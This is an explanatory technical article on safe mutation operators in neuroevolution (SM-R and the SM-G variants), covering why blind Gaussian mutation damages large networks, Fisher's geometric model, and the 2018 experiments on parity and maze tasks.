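# Safe mutation: limiting how far a neural network's behaviour moves from one generation to the next

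## Why random mutation breaks large neural networks

Neuroevolution trains neural networks by variation and selection. A program makes altered copies of a network, measures how well each copy does at a task, and uses the results to choose where the next round starts. The program usually alters a copy by adding a small random number to every weight, without regard to how the change affects the network's behaviour. This works well enough in small networks, but in a large one it tends to destroy abilities the network already had. Safe mutation methods shape or scale the random change so that the new network's outputs stay close to the old one's. Lehman, Chen and colleagues at Uber AI Labs proposed safe mutation in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (2018).

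A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input, such as the pixels of a game screen or the words of a prompt, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the output. Once the designer has fixed the layout, the weights alone determine how the network maps inputs to outputs. So we can write the network as a single list of weights, θ, and picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. That space may have a thousand dimensions for a simulated robot's controller and has billions for a language model.

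### The loop

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of separate networks. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, used a deliberately bare one. Every network in the population plays the task and earns a reward, for example its score in an Atari game. The T best become parents. To make an offspring, the program picks one parent at random and computes

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the change. It repeats this until one place in the new population is left, and that place goes to an unaltered copy of the best network so far (elitism). Scores are partly luck, so the researchers ran the top ten networks through 30 further episodes before naming the best. One such round is a generation.

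An evolution strategy (ES), in the sense that matters here, keeps one central network and treats its offspring as measurements. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the method could train sizeable networks for games and simulated walking, and *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) extended it to all the weights of language models with billions of them. In the version that Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, describe, the program draws N perturbations ε₁, ε₂ and so on, evaluates each offspring θ + σεᵢ, and records its reward Rᵢ. It then turns each reward into a z-score, Zᵢ, by subtracting the population's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The update is

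θ_new = θ + (α/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

with α as the step size. The program throws the offspring away and starts again from θ_new.

Suppose a network has one weight and two offspring, with perturbations of +1 and −1 and rewards of 5 and 3. The rewards' z-scores are +1 and −1, so both terms of the sum are +1 and the weight rises by α. The rule does not use the parent's reward, so the weight would rise by the same amount whether the parent scored 2 or 10.

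Genetic algorithms are therefore more vulnerable to destructive mutation than ES. A genetic algorithm improves only if some offspring beats the best network so far, whereas an ES needs only the differences among its offspring to indicate a useful direction. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues thought it crucial that some perturbations produce a better network. Dailey and colleagues have since recorded long stretches of training in which a 7-billion-weight language model kept improving even though virtually every offspring was worse than its parent.

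### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

The setting σ controls how far an offspring lies from its parent in weight space. With d weights, the distance is almost exactly σ√d. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001 in their language-model runs. For 7 billion weights, that gives a distance of about 84, even though no single weight moves by more than a few thousandths or so.

The distance between a parent's weights and its offspring's is a poor guide to what the offspring does. If a network's output is 100a + 0.01b, where a and b are weights, raising a by 0.1 shifts the output by 10, while raising b by 0.1 shifts it by 0.001. Both changes move the weights the same distance, but the first has 10,000 times the effect. Conversely, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, may change the list of weights a good deal but leaves the function exactly the same.

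Something similar holds in trained language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained a model with an ES and then copied only the largest weight changes back into the original. The top 5% of changes gave most of the improvement, and the smaller half gave almost none. Dailey and colleagues estimate that an ES update moves a 7-billion-weight model about 15,000 times as far in directions irrelevant to the task as it does towards higher reward.

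Limiting a change in behaviour therefore requires measuring behaviour. Lehman and colleagues use recorded states, which are inputs stored while the parent performed its task. They run parent and offspring on the same states, square the difference between each pair of outputs, sum over the outputs, and average over the states to get the divergence. Suppose there are two outputs and two recorded states. The parent's outputs are (0.5, 0.2) in the first state and (0.9, 0.4) in the second, and the offspring's are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.5). The squared differences sum to 0.01 in the first state and 0.05 in the second, so the divergence is 0.03. This measurement needs no new trial of the task, which is especially useful when trials are slow, but it leaves out any change in behaviour in situations the parent never met.

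A language model's output is a probability distribution over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the difference between two such distributions is usually measured by the KL divergence. The KL divergence from P to Q is the sum of P · ln(P/Q) over all outcomes, in nats. If the parent gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the offspring gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence from parent to offspring is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. From offspring to parent it is about 0.37, so the order matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies this measure to single weights by running a model over a text twice, the second time with one weight set to zero, and taking the KL divergence between the two predictions at every position.

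KL divergence can also compare two search distributions, the distributions over weights from which an evolution strategy draws its offspring. Trust regions often use it this way to limit how far one update may move. But a small KL divergence between search distributions need not mean a small KL divergence between the networks' outputs.

### Weights of very unequal sensitivity

Random mutation treats all weights alike, even though changing some affects the network's behaviour more than changing others. Lehman and colleagues point to depth as one cause. A change to a weight just after the input alters what every later layer receives, whereas a change near the output affects only the few layers that remain.

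The problem is worse in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, because the same weight acts repeatedly. If a signal passes through one recurrent weight 50 times, a weight of 1.0 leaves it unchanged, a weight of 1.1 makes it about 117 times larger, and a weight of 0.9 shrinks it to about half a percent of its original size.

In some language models, changing one or a few weights can ruin the output. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in LLaMA2-13B, which has 13 billion weights, multiplying one weight in a normalisation module by four reduced the output to nonsense, while altering others in the same kind of module had no noticeable effect. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few such weights to zero in OLMo-1B, and its perplexity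 (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens its predictions leave open) rose 3,663-fold. Four other models collapsed in the same way. In five further models, the researchers selected weights by size alone instead, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Those models may lack such weights, or size may be a poor way to find them.

These interventions are far larger than the change of a thousandth that an ES makes to each weight, so they don't show that ordinary mutation breaks a language model through its super weights. But they show how much sensitivity can vary between weights. If all weights share a single σ, a value small enough for the most sensitive ones barely explores the rest. The 2018 operators address this directly. SM-R rescales the whole perturbation, and SM-G gives each weight its own scaling factor.

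### Many dimensions

Even if every weight were equally sensitive, the number of weights alone would cause trouble. A 1930 model by the geneticist Ronald Fisher shows why. Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space of n traits, with fitness falling with distance from a single best point. A mutation is a step of length r in a random direction, and the question is how often it brings the organism closer to the best point.

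Let z be the present distance to the best point. A step exactly sideways ends slightly further away, by Pythagoras, so a helpful step must also make some headway towards the best point, specifically more than r²/(2z). But a random step in n dimensions spreads its length over all of them, and its part along any one direction is typically only about r/√n. The ratio of the headway required to the headway typical is

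x = r√n / (2z)

and the chance that the step helps is 1 − Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give this formula for large n and note that it also holds for Gaussian mutations, the kind used in neuroevolution.

When a random step is a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.1z), the chance of improvement is about 31% at n = 100 dimensions. At n = 1,000 it is under 6%, and at n = 10,000 it is about 3 in 10 million. The chance falls even faster when a network is mutated blindly, because with a fixed σ the step also gets longer as dimensions are added.

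Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019) explain in their review, *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, that the chance of improvement approaches one half as the step size r approaches zero, but smaller steps also make less progress. To keep the 31% chance at n = 1,000,000, a step can cover only a thousandth of the distance to the optimum, and since nearly all of that movement is sideways, a successful step closes only about a millionth of the distance. The review describes the same trade-off in biology. Motoo Kimura found that mutations of intermediate size contribute most, because mutations with small advantages are often lost by chance, and H. Allen Orr found that adaptation slows at least in proportion to the number of traits.

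This does not carry over to neural networks if n is taken literally as the number of weights. Such and colleagues evolved networks of over four million weights with blind Gaussian mutation, and across 13 Atari games the results were roughly on a par with the gradient-based methods of the day. Choosing σ by experiment helped, but if the weights had acted as four million truly independent traits, a suitable σ would have made evolution very slow. Instead, some runs passed the final score of DQN, a standard learning method, within a few generations.

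n is better read as the number of independent directions that affect the reward. In a simple example from Salimans and colleagues, giving a linear regression every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder.

Pretrained language models are an even stronger exception to the claim that random mutation breaks large networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and found that the share of perturbations that improved performance on a task grew with the size of the model. But across seven tasks, from arithmetic to chemistry, the perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

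Dailey and colleagues sampled random perturbations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of the same family, before and during training on two kinds of puzzle. Before training, larger perturbations spread the rewards more widely but barely changed their average. After 100 updates, larger perturbations consistently lowered the reward, and after 500, the offspring on the Sudoku task scored several standard deviations below the parent.

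Fisher's model accounts for the difference fairly well. Far from the optimum, z is large and x is small, so a random step has a decent chance of helping. As training brings the network closer, x grows and a step of the same size becomes unlikely to help. Blind mutation is therefore most destructive to a network that is already good at its task. The formula Dailey and colleagues derive for how far offspring fall below their parent, measured in standard deviations, reduces to Fisher's x when the reward curves equally in all directions, there is no measurement noise, and steps are short.

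### Two meanings of "safe"

Lehman and colleagues call a mutation safe if it does not wreck the network's existing abilities. Stanley and Clune (2017), in *Welcoming the Era of Deep Neuroevolution*, give the example of a network that can steer through a maze. Most of its ordinary mutants can no longer reach the end, while most of its safe mutants still can and take varied routes to get there.

Calling a mutation "safe" can mean that the offspring still works or that it does no harm. Divergence measures only how closely the offspring resembles its parent, so an offspring that behaves exactly like a dangerous parent gets a perfect score. But if people have tested the parent thoroughly and found it harmless, they can reasonably extend some of that trust to an offspring that behaves almost identically, at least in the situations the tests covered. If each mutation leaves the offspring working,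 will many generations of selection for reward produce a network that does no harm?

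## How safe mutation operators rescale a perturbation

Lehman and colleagues start with a blind perturbation, δ = σε, and alter it before adding it to the parent's weights. Safe mutation through rescaling (SM-R) changes the perturbation's length but keeps its direction. Safe mutation through gradients (SM-G) shrinks the perturbation for weights that strongly affect the outputs and enlarges it for weights that hardly affect them.

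Both operators rely on the recorded states. If the parent's weights are θ, its recorded states are x₁ to x_I, and f_k(x; θ) is its k-th output for input x, the divergence caused by a perturbation δ is

D(δ) = (1/I) · Σᵢ Σₖ ( f_k(xᵢ; θ) − f_k(xᵢ; θ + δ) )²

Measuring D needs no new trial of the task, but that saves little time when running the network is the slow part. In a first-person maze task that Lehman and colleagues used, running the network took most of the time even with blind mutation, and SM-G added backward passes.

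### SM-R: choosing the length

SM-R draws a random direction in weight space, then uses a line search to find how far to move along it for D to reach a target value. The program tries a length, measures D, and adjusts the length until D is close enough to the target. The researcher sets this target divergence instead of σ. Each step of the search requires one forward pass over the recorded states, provided they fit into a single batch. The network does not need to be differentiable.

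If a network with two weights, a and b, outputs 10a + 0.1b in every recorded state, a raw perturbation of (0.1, 0.1) changes the output by 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01. To find a perturbation that changes it by only 0.1, which is a divergence of 0.01, a simple search can keep halving the original. The divergence falls from 1.02 to 0.255, 0.064, 0.016 and then 0.004, so the right length is between an eighth and a sixteenth of the original. A few more attempts in that range narrow it to about 0.099 of the original length, which gives a mutation of (0.0099, 0.0099).

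This mutation has the intended effect on the output, but 99% of that effect comes from weight a. To make the change in a tolerable, SM-R shrinks the change in weight b by the same factor, although the original change in b was harmless. If the task required b to rise by 1, it would take about 100 such mutations, all in the right direction. SM-R therefore has the same main drawback as using a single σ for all weights.

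### SM-G: scaling each weight

To treat weights differently, the operator needs to know how strongly each one affects the outputs. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion gives a good estimate:

f_k(xᵢ; θ + δ) ≈ f_k(xᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ gᵢⱼₖ δⱼ

Here gᵢⱼₖ is the slope of output k with respect to weight j in recorded state i. A slope of 10 means that raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.1. SM-G combines a weight's slopes across outputs and states into one positive number, its sensitivity sⱼ, and divides the weight's perturbation by it:

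δⱼ(adjusted) = δⱼ / sⱼ

In the two-weight example the sensitivities are 10 and 0.1, so the raw perturbation (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.01, 1). Each weight now contributes 0.1 to the output, for a total of 0.2. To match the output change of 0.1 under SM-R, we halve the perturbation to (0.005, 0.5). Compared with SM-R, a then changes about half as much and b about fifty times as much. Search can now explore both weights at once. The drawback is the large change in b, which would matter in any unrecorded state where the output depends more heavily on b.

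The halving belongs to the comparison and not to the operator. SM-G as Lehman and colleagues define it stops after the division.

A backward pass, the calculation used in ordinary neural network training, gives the slopes of one number with respect to all the weights at once. In ordinary training that number is the error, and its slopes are used to choose which way to move each weight. SM-G uses the slopes of the outputs instead, and only to decide how far each weight may move. The direction stays random, apart from the reshaping. The network must therefore be differentiable, but the task and its reward need not be. Lehman and colleagues compare this rescaling to Adam, a widely used training method that in effect takes smaller steps in weights where the slope of the error is large.

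In a recurrent network, the backward pass runs through the time steps, so a weight's sensitivity includes the effects that build up as the network reuses that weight.

### Absolute and summed gradients

The three variants of SM-G differ in how they estimate sensitivity. SM-G-ABS averages the absolute slopes over the recorded states for each output, then combines the outputs as one would combine the sides of a right-angled triangle:

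sⱼ = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) Σᵢ |gᵢⱼₖ| )² )

SM-G-ABS uses absolute values because a change that raises an output in one state and lowers it in another is still a change. This adds computation. A backward pass is efficient when it can sum the slopes for a whole batch of states, but SM-G-ABS needs each state's slopes separately to take their absolute values. With 2018 software, that meant a forward and a backward pass for every recorded state. For 256 states and two outputs, the program must compute 512 separate sets of slopes.

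SM-G-SUM leaves out the absolute values and lets the slopes add up:

sⱼ = √( Σₖ ( Σᵢ gᵢⱼₖ )² )

SM-G-SUM needs only one forward pass over the batch and one backward pass for each output, so two backward passes in the same case. Its weakness is that slopes of opposite sign cancel, which Lehman and colleagues call washout. In their supplement, they use a model with outputs 100w₀x₀ and 0.1w₁x₁ and record two states, with inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The slope of the first output with respect to w₀ is 100 in one state and −100 in the other, so SM-G-SUM assigns w₀ a sensitivity of zero, while SM-G-ABS assigns it 100.

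SM-G-SUM can also fail when gradients only partly cancel across states. Suppose the two-weight network has two recorded states, with outputs 10a + 0.1b in one and −9a + 0.1b in the other. SM-G-ABS gives sensitivities of 9.5 and 0.1, which rescale the raw perturbation (0.1, 0.1) to about (0.011, 1), with a divergence of 0.02. SM-G-SUM gives sensitivities of 1 and 0.2, which rescale it to (0.1, 0.5). The divergence is then about 0.91, the same as for the raw perturbation, because a still changes by 0.1.

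SM-G-SUM also leaves out the division by I. Lehman and colleagues found that this improved performance and suggest that it may counteract washout. If every parent has the same number of recorded states, dividing by I scales every sensitivity by the same factor, so changing σ would have the same effect. The omission makes a real difference when the number of states varies, because parents with more states then tend to get smaller mutations. It could also help by bringing a suitable σ into the range the researchers searched.

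### The second-order variant

SM-G-SO works from the divergence D itself, but the slope of D with respect to every weight is zero at the parent. When δ = 0, the two networks being compared are identical, so D is zero. D is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so the parent is at a minimum of D.

The weights do differ in how sharply the bowl curves. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives with an entry for every pair of weights, describes that curvature. In the original two-weight example D = (10δ_a + 0.1δ_b)², so

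H = [ 200, 2 ; 2, 0.02 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. A short step δ away from the parent, the slope of D is approximately Hδ. For the raw perturbation (0.1, 0.1), that is (20.2, 0.202). SM-G-SO takes the square root of the absolute value of each entry as the sensitivity:

s = √|Hδ|

This gives 4.49 for a and 0.449 for b.

For a network with a million weights, the full Hessian would have a trillion entries, but the program never needs to write it out. It can take the slopes of D, multiply each by the matching entry of δ, add up the products, and differentiate that sum again. The result is Hδ, which Lehman and colleagues say takes one extra backward pass. The calculation also largely avoids washout, because the curvature in a weight depends on the squares of its slopes. Slopes of 10 and −9 contribute 100 and 81, which don't cancel.

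In the two-weight example, SM-G-SO evens out the weights' effects less than SM-G-ABS does. The slopes differ by a factor of 100. Because both weights feed the same output, each entry of Hδ is that weight's slope times a common factor, and taking the square root leaves sensitivities that differ by only a factor of 10. The mutation, once rescaled to an output change of 0.1, is about (0.0091, 0.091). If each weight had its own output, as in the supplement's model, its slope would enter squared and the square root would restore the full ratio. In a large network thousands of weights share a few outputs, so SM-G-SO probably equalises their effects only in part.

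The sensitivities from SM-G-ABS and SM-G-SUM depend only on the parent, so the program can calculate them once and reuse them for all its offspring, but SM-G-SO needs a new calculation for each perturbation. Since δ also appears under the square root in its denominator, doubling σ in SM-G-SO makes the final mutation only about 1.4 times as long.

### Weights that seem to have no effect

Dividing by sensitivity is risky when the sensitivity is close to zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. If such a unit stays at zero in every recorded state, the weights leading into it have slopes of exactly zero, and the formula divides by zero. If the slopes are tiny, the formula allows an enormous change. A large enough change could switch the unit on, and the slopes at the parent don't reflect that effect.

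An obvious remedy is to set a minimum value for the sensitivity, but Lehman and colleagues do not mention one in their paper or its supplement. *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bodnar, Day and Lió, 2019) uses SM-G-SUM for robot controllers, with batches of 256 stored states, and its printed formula has no minimum either.

A floor does appear in the code that Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) released for *ERL-Re²*, another method that combines evolution with reinforcement learning. Their mutation function follows SM-G-SUM and is described in a comment as based on Uber's code, so the floor may have come from there. The function replaces sensitivities of exactly zero with 1 and raises any others below 0.01 to 0.01. A weight can therefore move at most 100 times as far as in the raw perturbation. Oddly, a weight with a sensitivity of 0.0001 moves that maximum distance, while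 one with a sensitivity of zero moves only as far as in the raw perturbation.

The cautious treatment of zeros does little harm when a weight really has no effect, but it helps less when the zero comes from washout. In the supplement's model, w₀ has a summed slope of zero, so this code would mutate it by the raw amount, even though the output changes 100 times as fast as w₀.

A floor also does not correct errors in the Taylor expansion. Consider a signal of 1 that passes 50 times through a recurrent weight of 0.9, with no nonlinear function in between. The output is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and its slope with respect to the weight is about 0.29, far above the floor. Rescaling turns a raw perturbation of 0.001 into 0.0035, and the output rises by 0.0011, close to the predicted 0.001. But a raw perturbation of 0.1 becomes 0.35, which raises the weight to 1.25. The expansion predicts that the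 output will rise by 0.1, but it rises to about 68,000. Real recurrent networks usually squash their signals, which would prevent an explosion on this scale, but the estimate can still be badly wrong when a step is long enough for the slope to change along the way.

### Aiming at a limit, reshaping, and enforcing one

SM-R searches for the perturbation length that produces a chosen divergence, measured on the recorded states. If the search succeeds, the offspring differs from its parent by about that amount. The setting is a target rather than an upper limit, so when a perturbation would barely have changed the outputs, SM-R lengthens it until they change enough. In the two-weight example, the two contributions cancel along the direction (0.01, −1), so the output doesn't change however long the perturbation is. The search could not reach the target and would need a rule for when to stop.

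The target also applies to an average over the recorded states. Suppose a network has two outputs between 0 and 1, and the program has recorded 400 states. A divergence of 0.005 could mean that the outputs change slightly in every state, or that both flip completely in one state, for a squared difference of 2, and stay the same in the other 399.

SM-G doesn't aim at any divergence. It changes the relative sizes of the changes to different weights, and σ sets the overall strength. We can work out what this implies for a single recorded state. To first order, output k changes by the sum of gⱼₖδⱼ/sⱼ over all the weights. The raw perturbations δⱼ are independent, each with variance σ², so the expected square of this change is σ² times the sum of gⱼₖ²/sⱼ². With one state, sⱼ² is the sum of gⱼₖ² over the outputs. Adding up the outputs therefore leaves exactly σ² for each weight, and with d weights

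expected D ≈ σ²d

For the two-weight example with σ = 0.1, this gives 0.02, and its square root, about 0.14, is the typical output change. An individual mutation can produce a much larger or smaller change. The raw perturbation (0.1, 0.1) gave a change of 0.2 before the halving, while (0.1, −0.1) becomes (0.01, −1) and gives no change.

So the same σ permits more divergence in a larger network. Lehman and colleagues tuned σ on a 32-layer network with about half a million weights, then reused the value on a 64-layer network with about a million. Other things being equal, this would have doubled the expected divergence.

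A grid search set the strength of each operator for each task. It tried six values between 0.0001 and 0.1, ran evolution eight times with each, and kept the value with the best average performance. The table gives the resulting values for two small networks, one for judging whether a sequence of four bits contains an odd number of ones and one for steering a robot through a maze.

| Operator | What the number sets | Bit sequences (about 1,300 weights) | Robot maze (1,266 weights) |
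|---|---|---|---|
| Blind mutation | σ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SM-R | target divergence | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| SM-G-ABS | σ before division | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| SM-G-SUM | σ before division | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| SM-G-SO | σ before division | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The best σ for SM-G-SUM is a hundred times larger in the maze, although the networks are almost the same size. Part of the gap may arise because SM-G-SUM does not divide by I, and a long run through a maze can supply more states than a few short sequences. A value of σ that produces mild mutations in one task could produce drastic ones in another.

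When several states are recorded and every weight has some effect on the outputs, the expected divergence of SM-G-ABS is, to first order, at least σ²d. In the maze this bound is about 0.03, roughly six times the divergence that SM-R aimed for. SM-G-ABS, which spreads its changes across all the weights, was therefore probably not the operator that changed the network's behaviour least. Its benefit may have come as much from the kinds of variation it produced as from the amount.

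Safe mutation needs no extra trials to make each mutation, since neither operator runs the task or uses the reward. But the grid search for the mutation strength took 48 preliminary runs per task for each operator, including blind mutation. The code that Lehman and colleagues released leaves the user to choose the strength, which can be any number.

Because the operators ignore reward, they can also be used in evolutionary experiments that have no fixed goal. But they cannot distinguish a beneficial change from a harmful one of the same size. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli later used the term "safe mutations" for a different kind of operator, which explores safer actions using unsafe states the agent has already visited.

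To enforce a limit on divergence, a program would have to measure the divergence of each finished offspring and shrink or reject any mutation that exceeded the limit. The function in the code from Li and colleagues adds the reshaped perturbation to the weights without measuring the result. Uber's patent *Training of artificial neural networks using safe mutations based on output gradients*, filed in December 2018 and granted in June 2020 with Lehman, Stanley and Clune as inventors, comes closer. Its main claim describes setting a threshold on divergence and dividing a perturbation that would exceed it by sensitivity, so that the result falls within the threshold. Further claims add the line search from SM-R. Together, the claims cover the procedure in the two-weight example, which reshapes the perturbation and then rescales it.

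The patent also proposes setting the threshold by searching the network's past responses to perturbations for the largest divergence that did not cause an error, and basing the limit on that. This would tie the limit to consequences more directly than a grid search over performance does. But a mutation with a divergence of 0.05 may alter the one response that keeps a robot from hitting a wall, even if an earlier mutation with the same divergence altered only something unimportant.

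## What the 2018 safe mutation experiments found

Lehman and colleagues compared safe mutation with blind mutation on a short memory task and several versions of a maze. SM-R scales the perturbation to produce a set divergence, while SM-G reshapes it without a target divergence. The results therefore give some indication of whether controlling the amount of behavioural change helps more than spreading the change across the weights.

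The main experiments all used the same simple genetic algorithm. To choose a parent, the program picked five networks at random from the population and took the best. It then mutated every weight, without mixing in weights from a second parent. Offspring entered the population one at a time instead of replacing it all at once. A run ended when a network solved the task or the program reached its limit on evaluations, each of which is one network's attempt at the task.

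| Task | Hidden layers | Weights | Runs per operator | Evaluations allowed | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Parity | 2, recurrent | about 1,300 | 20 | 100,000 | blind, SM-R, all SM-G variants |
| Breadcrumb Hard Maze | 16 | 1,266 | 20 | 100,000 | blind, SM-R, all SM-G variants |
| The same maze, large networks | 32, 64 or 101 | about 500,000, 1 million or 200,000 | 20 | 50,000 | blind, SM-G-SUM, SM-G-SO |
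| Topdown Maze | 14 for vision, 2 for memory | 25,805 | 20 | 50,000 | blind, SM-G-SUM, SM-G-SO |
| First-person Maze | 12 for vision, 2 for memory | 20,573 | 30 | 50,000 | blind, SM-G-SUM, SM-G-SO |

### A two-weight model and a memory task

Before these experiments, Lehman and colleagues tried the operators on the model with outputs 100w₀x₀ and 0.1w₁x₁. The program kept one network at a time and mutated it up to 2,000 times, replacing it with an offspring only if the offspring scored better. In one task, both outputs had to equal 1 when both inputs were 1, so w₀ had to reach 0.01 and w₁ had to reach 10. The SM-G variants handled this task, but SM-R stopped making progress.

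With SM-R, the sensitive weight again uses up nearly all of the permitted change. At the target divergence of 0.5, w₁ typically moves by only about 0.007 per mutation, so it would need about 1,400 mutations in the right direction to reach 10. Each of those mutations would also shift the first output by about 0.7. SM-R did well on the easier task, where only w₁ mattered, because it could lengthen the perturbation until w₁ affected the output. Blind mutation with a well-chosen σ could solve that task faster than any of the safe operators.

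In the Recurrent Parity task, a network receives four bits one at a time and must tell whether the number of ones is odd. It has two recurrent layers of 20 units each. There are only 16 possible sequences, and the network trains on all of them, so the task tests memorisation, not generalisation. All three SM-G variants found solutions significantly faster than blind mutation (p < 0.001; a gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times if the operators were equally fast). SM-R was significantly faster only if the comparison included runs in which blind mutation never found a solution (p < 0.05).

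### The maze in small and large networks

In the Breadcrumb Hard Maze, a network steers a simulated wheeled robot. Its inputs are the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal, and its two outputs control speed and heading. A trial lasts at most 400 time steps, and the robot earns a higher reward the shorter its remaining path to the goal. The original maze was deceptive, with rewards that led robots the wrong way. Lehman and colleagues removed the deception so that the results would depend more on how well each mutation operator worked on a deep network.

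Only evolution with SM-G-ABS solved the maze in all 20 runs. After 60,000 evaluations, it had solved the maze in significantly more runs than blind mutation or SM-R. By the end, its lead over blind mutation was no longer statistically significant. With 20 runs per operator, this implies that blind mutation solved the maze in at least about 16. The main benefit of SM-G-ABS was therefore speed. SM-G-SO was also significantly faster than blind mutation (p < 0.001), SM-G-SUM was no better than blind mutation, and SM-R did worst.

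Lehman and colleagues suspect that washout held SM-G-SUM back. But the best σ for SM-G-SUM was 0.1, the largest value on the grid, so a larger one might have worked better.

The ranking of the operators changed when the researchers put much larger networks in the same maze. The 32-layer and 64-layer networks had 125 units in each layer, the 101-layer network had 48, and all three had shortcuts that carry signals past groups of four layers. Deeper networks succeeded less often with every operator tested, but SM-G-SUM solved the maze in significantly more runs than SM-G-SO or blind mutation at all three depths (p < 0.05). The researchers did not test SM-G-ABS or SM-R on these networks, so it is unclear whether SM-G-ABS, which did best with the small network, would still have beaten SM-G-SUM.

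It is hard to say why SM-G-SUM did so much better here. The large networks were deeper and wider, but they also had shortcuts and a different nonlinear function, and the population was 100 instead of 250. Any of these differences could have mattered. Lehman and colleagues say they do not know which properties of a task predict the best operator.

The maze did not need such large networks, since a network with 1,266 weights can solve it. But the experiment does show that a simple genetic algorithm can still find solutions when it has to search through a million weights, most of which the task doesn't need.

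### Mazes seen through pixels

The last two tasks were harder in a different way, because the network had to infer its position from images. In the Topdown Maze, it receives a greyscale picture of the three-by-three blocks around it and moves one block at a time, for at most 40 steps. It scores a point for each square of the correct route that it touches. Many junctions look identical, so it also has to keep track of where it has been. The network has 14 convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, followed by two layers of LSTM, a recurrent design that can hold information over many steps.

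SM-G-SUM and SM-G-SO solved the Topdown Maze consistently. Blind mutation solved it less often, and its successful runs took significantly more evaluations (p < 0.001).

The First-person Maze has the same layout, but the network sees a rendered 3D view and turns or moves in small increments. The network has 400 frames to solve the maze and repeats each action for four frames, so it can make at most 100 decisions. Over 30 runs per operator, SM-G-SUM and SM-G-SO again solved the maze significantly more often than blind mutation (p < 0.05).

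These are the most convincing results for SM-G, because both variants beat blind mutation on both tasks. The size of the advantage is less certain. In the Topdown Maze, the best σ for blind mutation was 0.1, the largest value tested, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap. In the First-person Maze, the best σ was 0.005, even though the layout was the same and the networks were similar. The two tasks may need different values because their images and movements differ, but eight preliminary runs per setting may also be too few to identify the best σ reliably.

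### Whether offspring keep their parent's abilities

Lehman and colleagues used the parity task to test directly whether safe mutations were less destructive, since solving a task sooner does not show this. They took one representative solution each from the runs with blind mutation, SM-G-SUM and SM-G-SO. They made 1,000 offspring of each solution, using the operator that had evolved it, and counted how many of the 16 sequences each offspring still classified correctly.

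Eight of the 16 sequences contain an odd number of ones, so even a network so damaged by mutation that it always gives the same answer scores 8. The SM-G variants produced a much larger share of high-scoring offspring than blind mutation did. This is the paper's most direct evidence that SM-G mutations are safe, meaning that they preserve a network's abilities.

Each operator used the mutation strength that had given it the best search results, and the SM-G variants also found solutions faster than blind mutation. So they can't have preserved the parent's abilities just by making tiny changes, which could also pass this test because an offspring identical to its parent keeps a perfect score.

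A more serious weakness is that each operator started from a different parent. Selection can favour networks that tolerate the mutations they regularly undergo, so part of the difference may come from the parent networks rather than the operators. Applying all three operators to the same network would separate these effects. Stanley and Clune's published maze animations come closer to this, since they compare ordinary and safe mutations of a single network. They show the same pattern but give no counts. The test also left out SM-R and SM-G-ABS.

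The parity task is also an unusually favourable case for safe mutation. It has only 16 sequences, so the recorded states can cover every situation the network will face. A robot in a maze, however, may make one different turn and reach a place where its outputs were never compared with its parent's.

### Reshaping the perturbation or controlling its size

SM-R helped least of the safe mutation operators, although it is the only one that measures the divergence and adjusts the perturbation to match a target. This suggests that reshaping the perturbation matters more than controlling the amount of change, since otherwise SM-R should have done at least as well as SM-G.

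SM-G-ABS's advantage is hard to explain by smaller changes to the network's outputs. In the Hard Maze, it probably changed them more than SM-R did, and it still solved the maze more often. In the parity task, where it also did well, it may have changed them less than SM-R, since the lower bound on its expected divergence is only about 0.0013, compared with SM-R's target of 0.005.

However, blind mutation also had a rough limit in these experiments, because the grid search had chosen a σ that worked well, and a σ that destroyed most offspring would have been unlikely to be chosen. SM-R made the limit more consistent by giving each mutation about the same effect on the outputs, whatever its direction and however sensitive the parent. The poor results for SM-R show that this consistency helped little, but they don't show what would happen without any limit.

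SM-R is also a poor substitute for a cap, because it lengthens mild perturbations as well as shortening drastic ones. A robot that stops just short of the goal may need only a slight correction, and a fixed target makes slight corrections unlikely. Lehman and colleagues did not test an operator that shortened only drastic perturbations, which might have done better.

Reshaping the perturbation did not always help. In the Hard Maze, SM-G-SUM did no better than blind mutation. If washout was the cause, reshaping helps only when the estimated sensitivities are roughly right. But SM-G-SUM performed best in the large networks, where washout could also have distorted its estimates.

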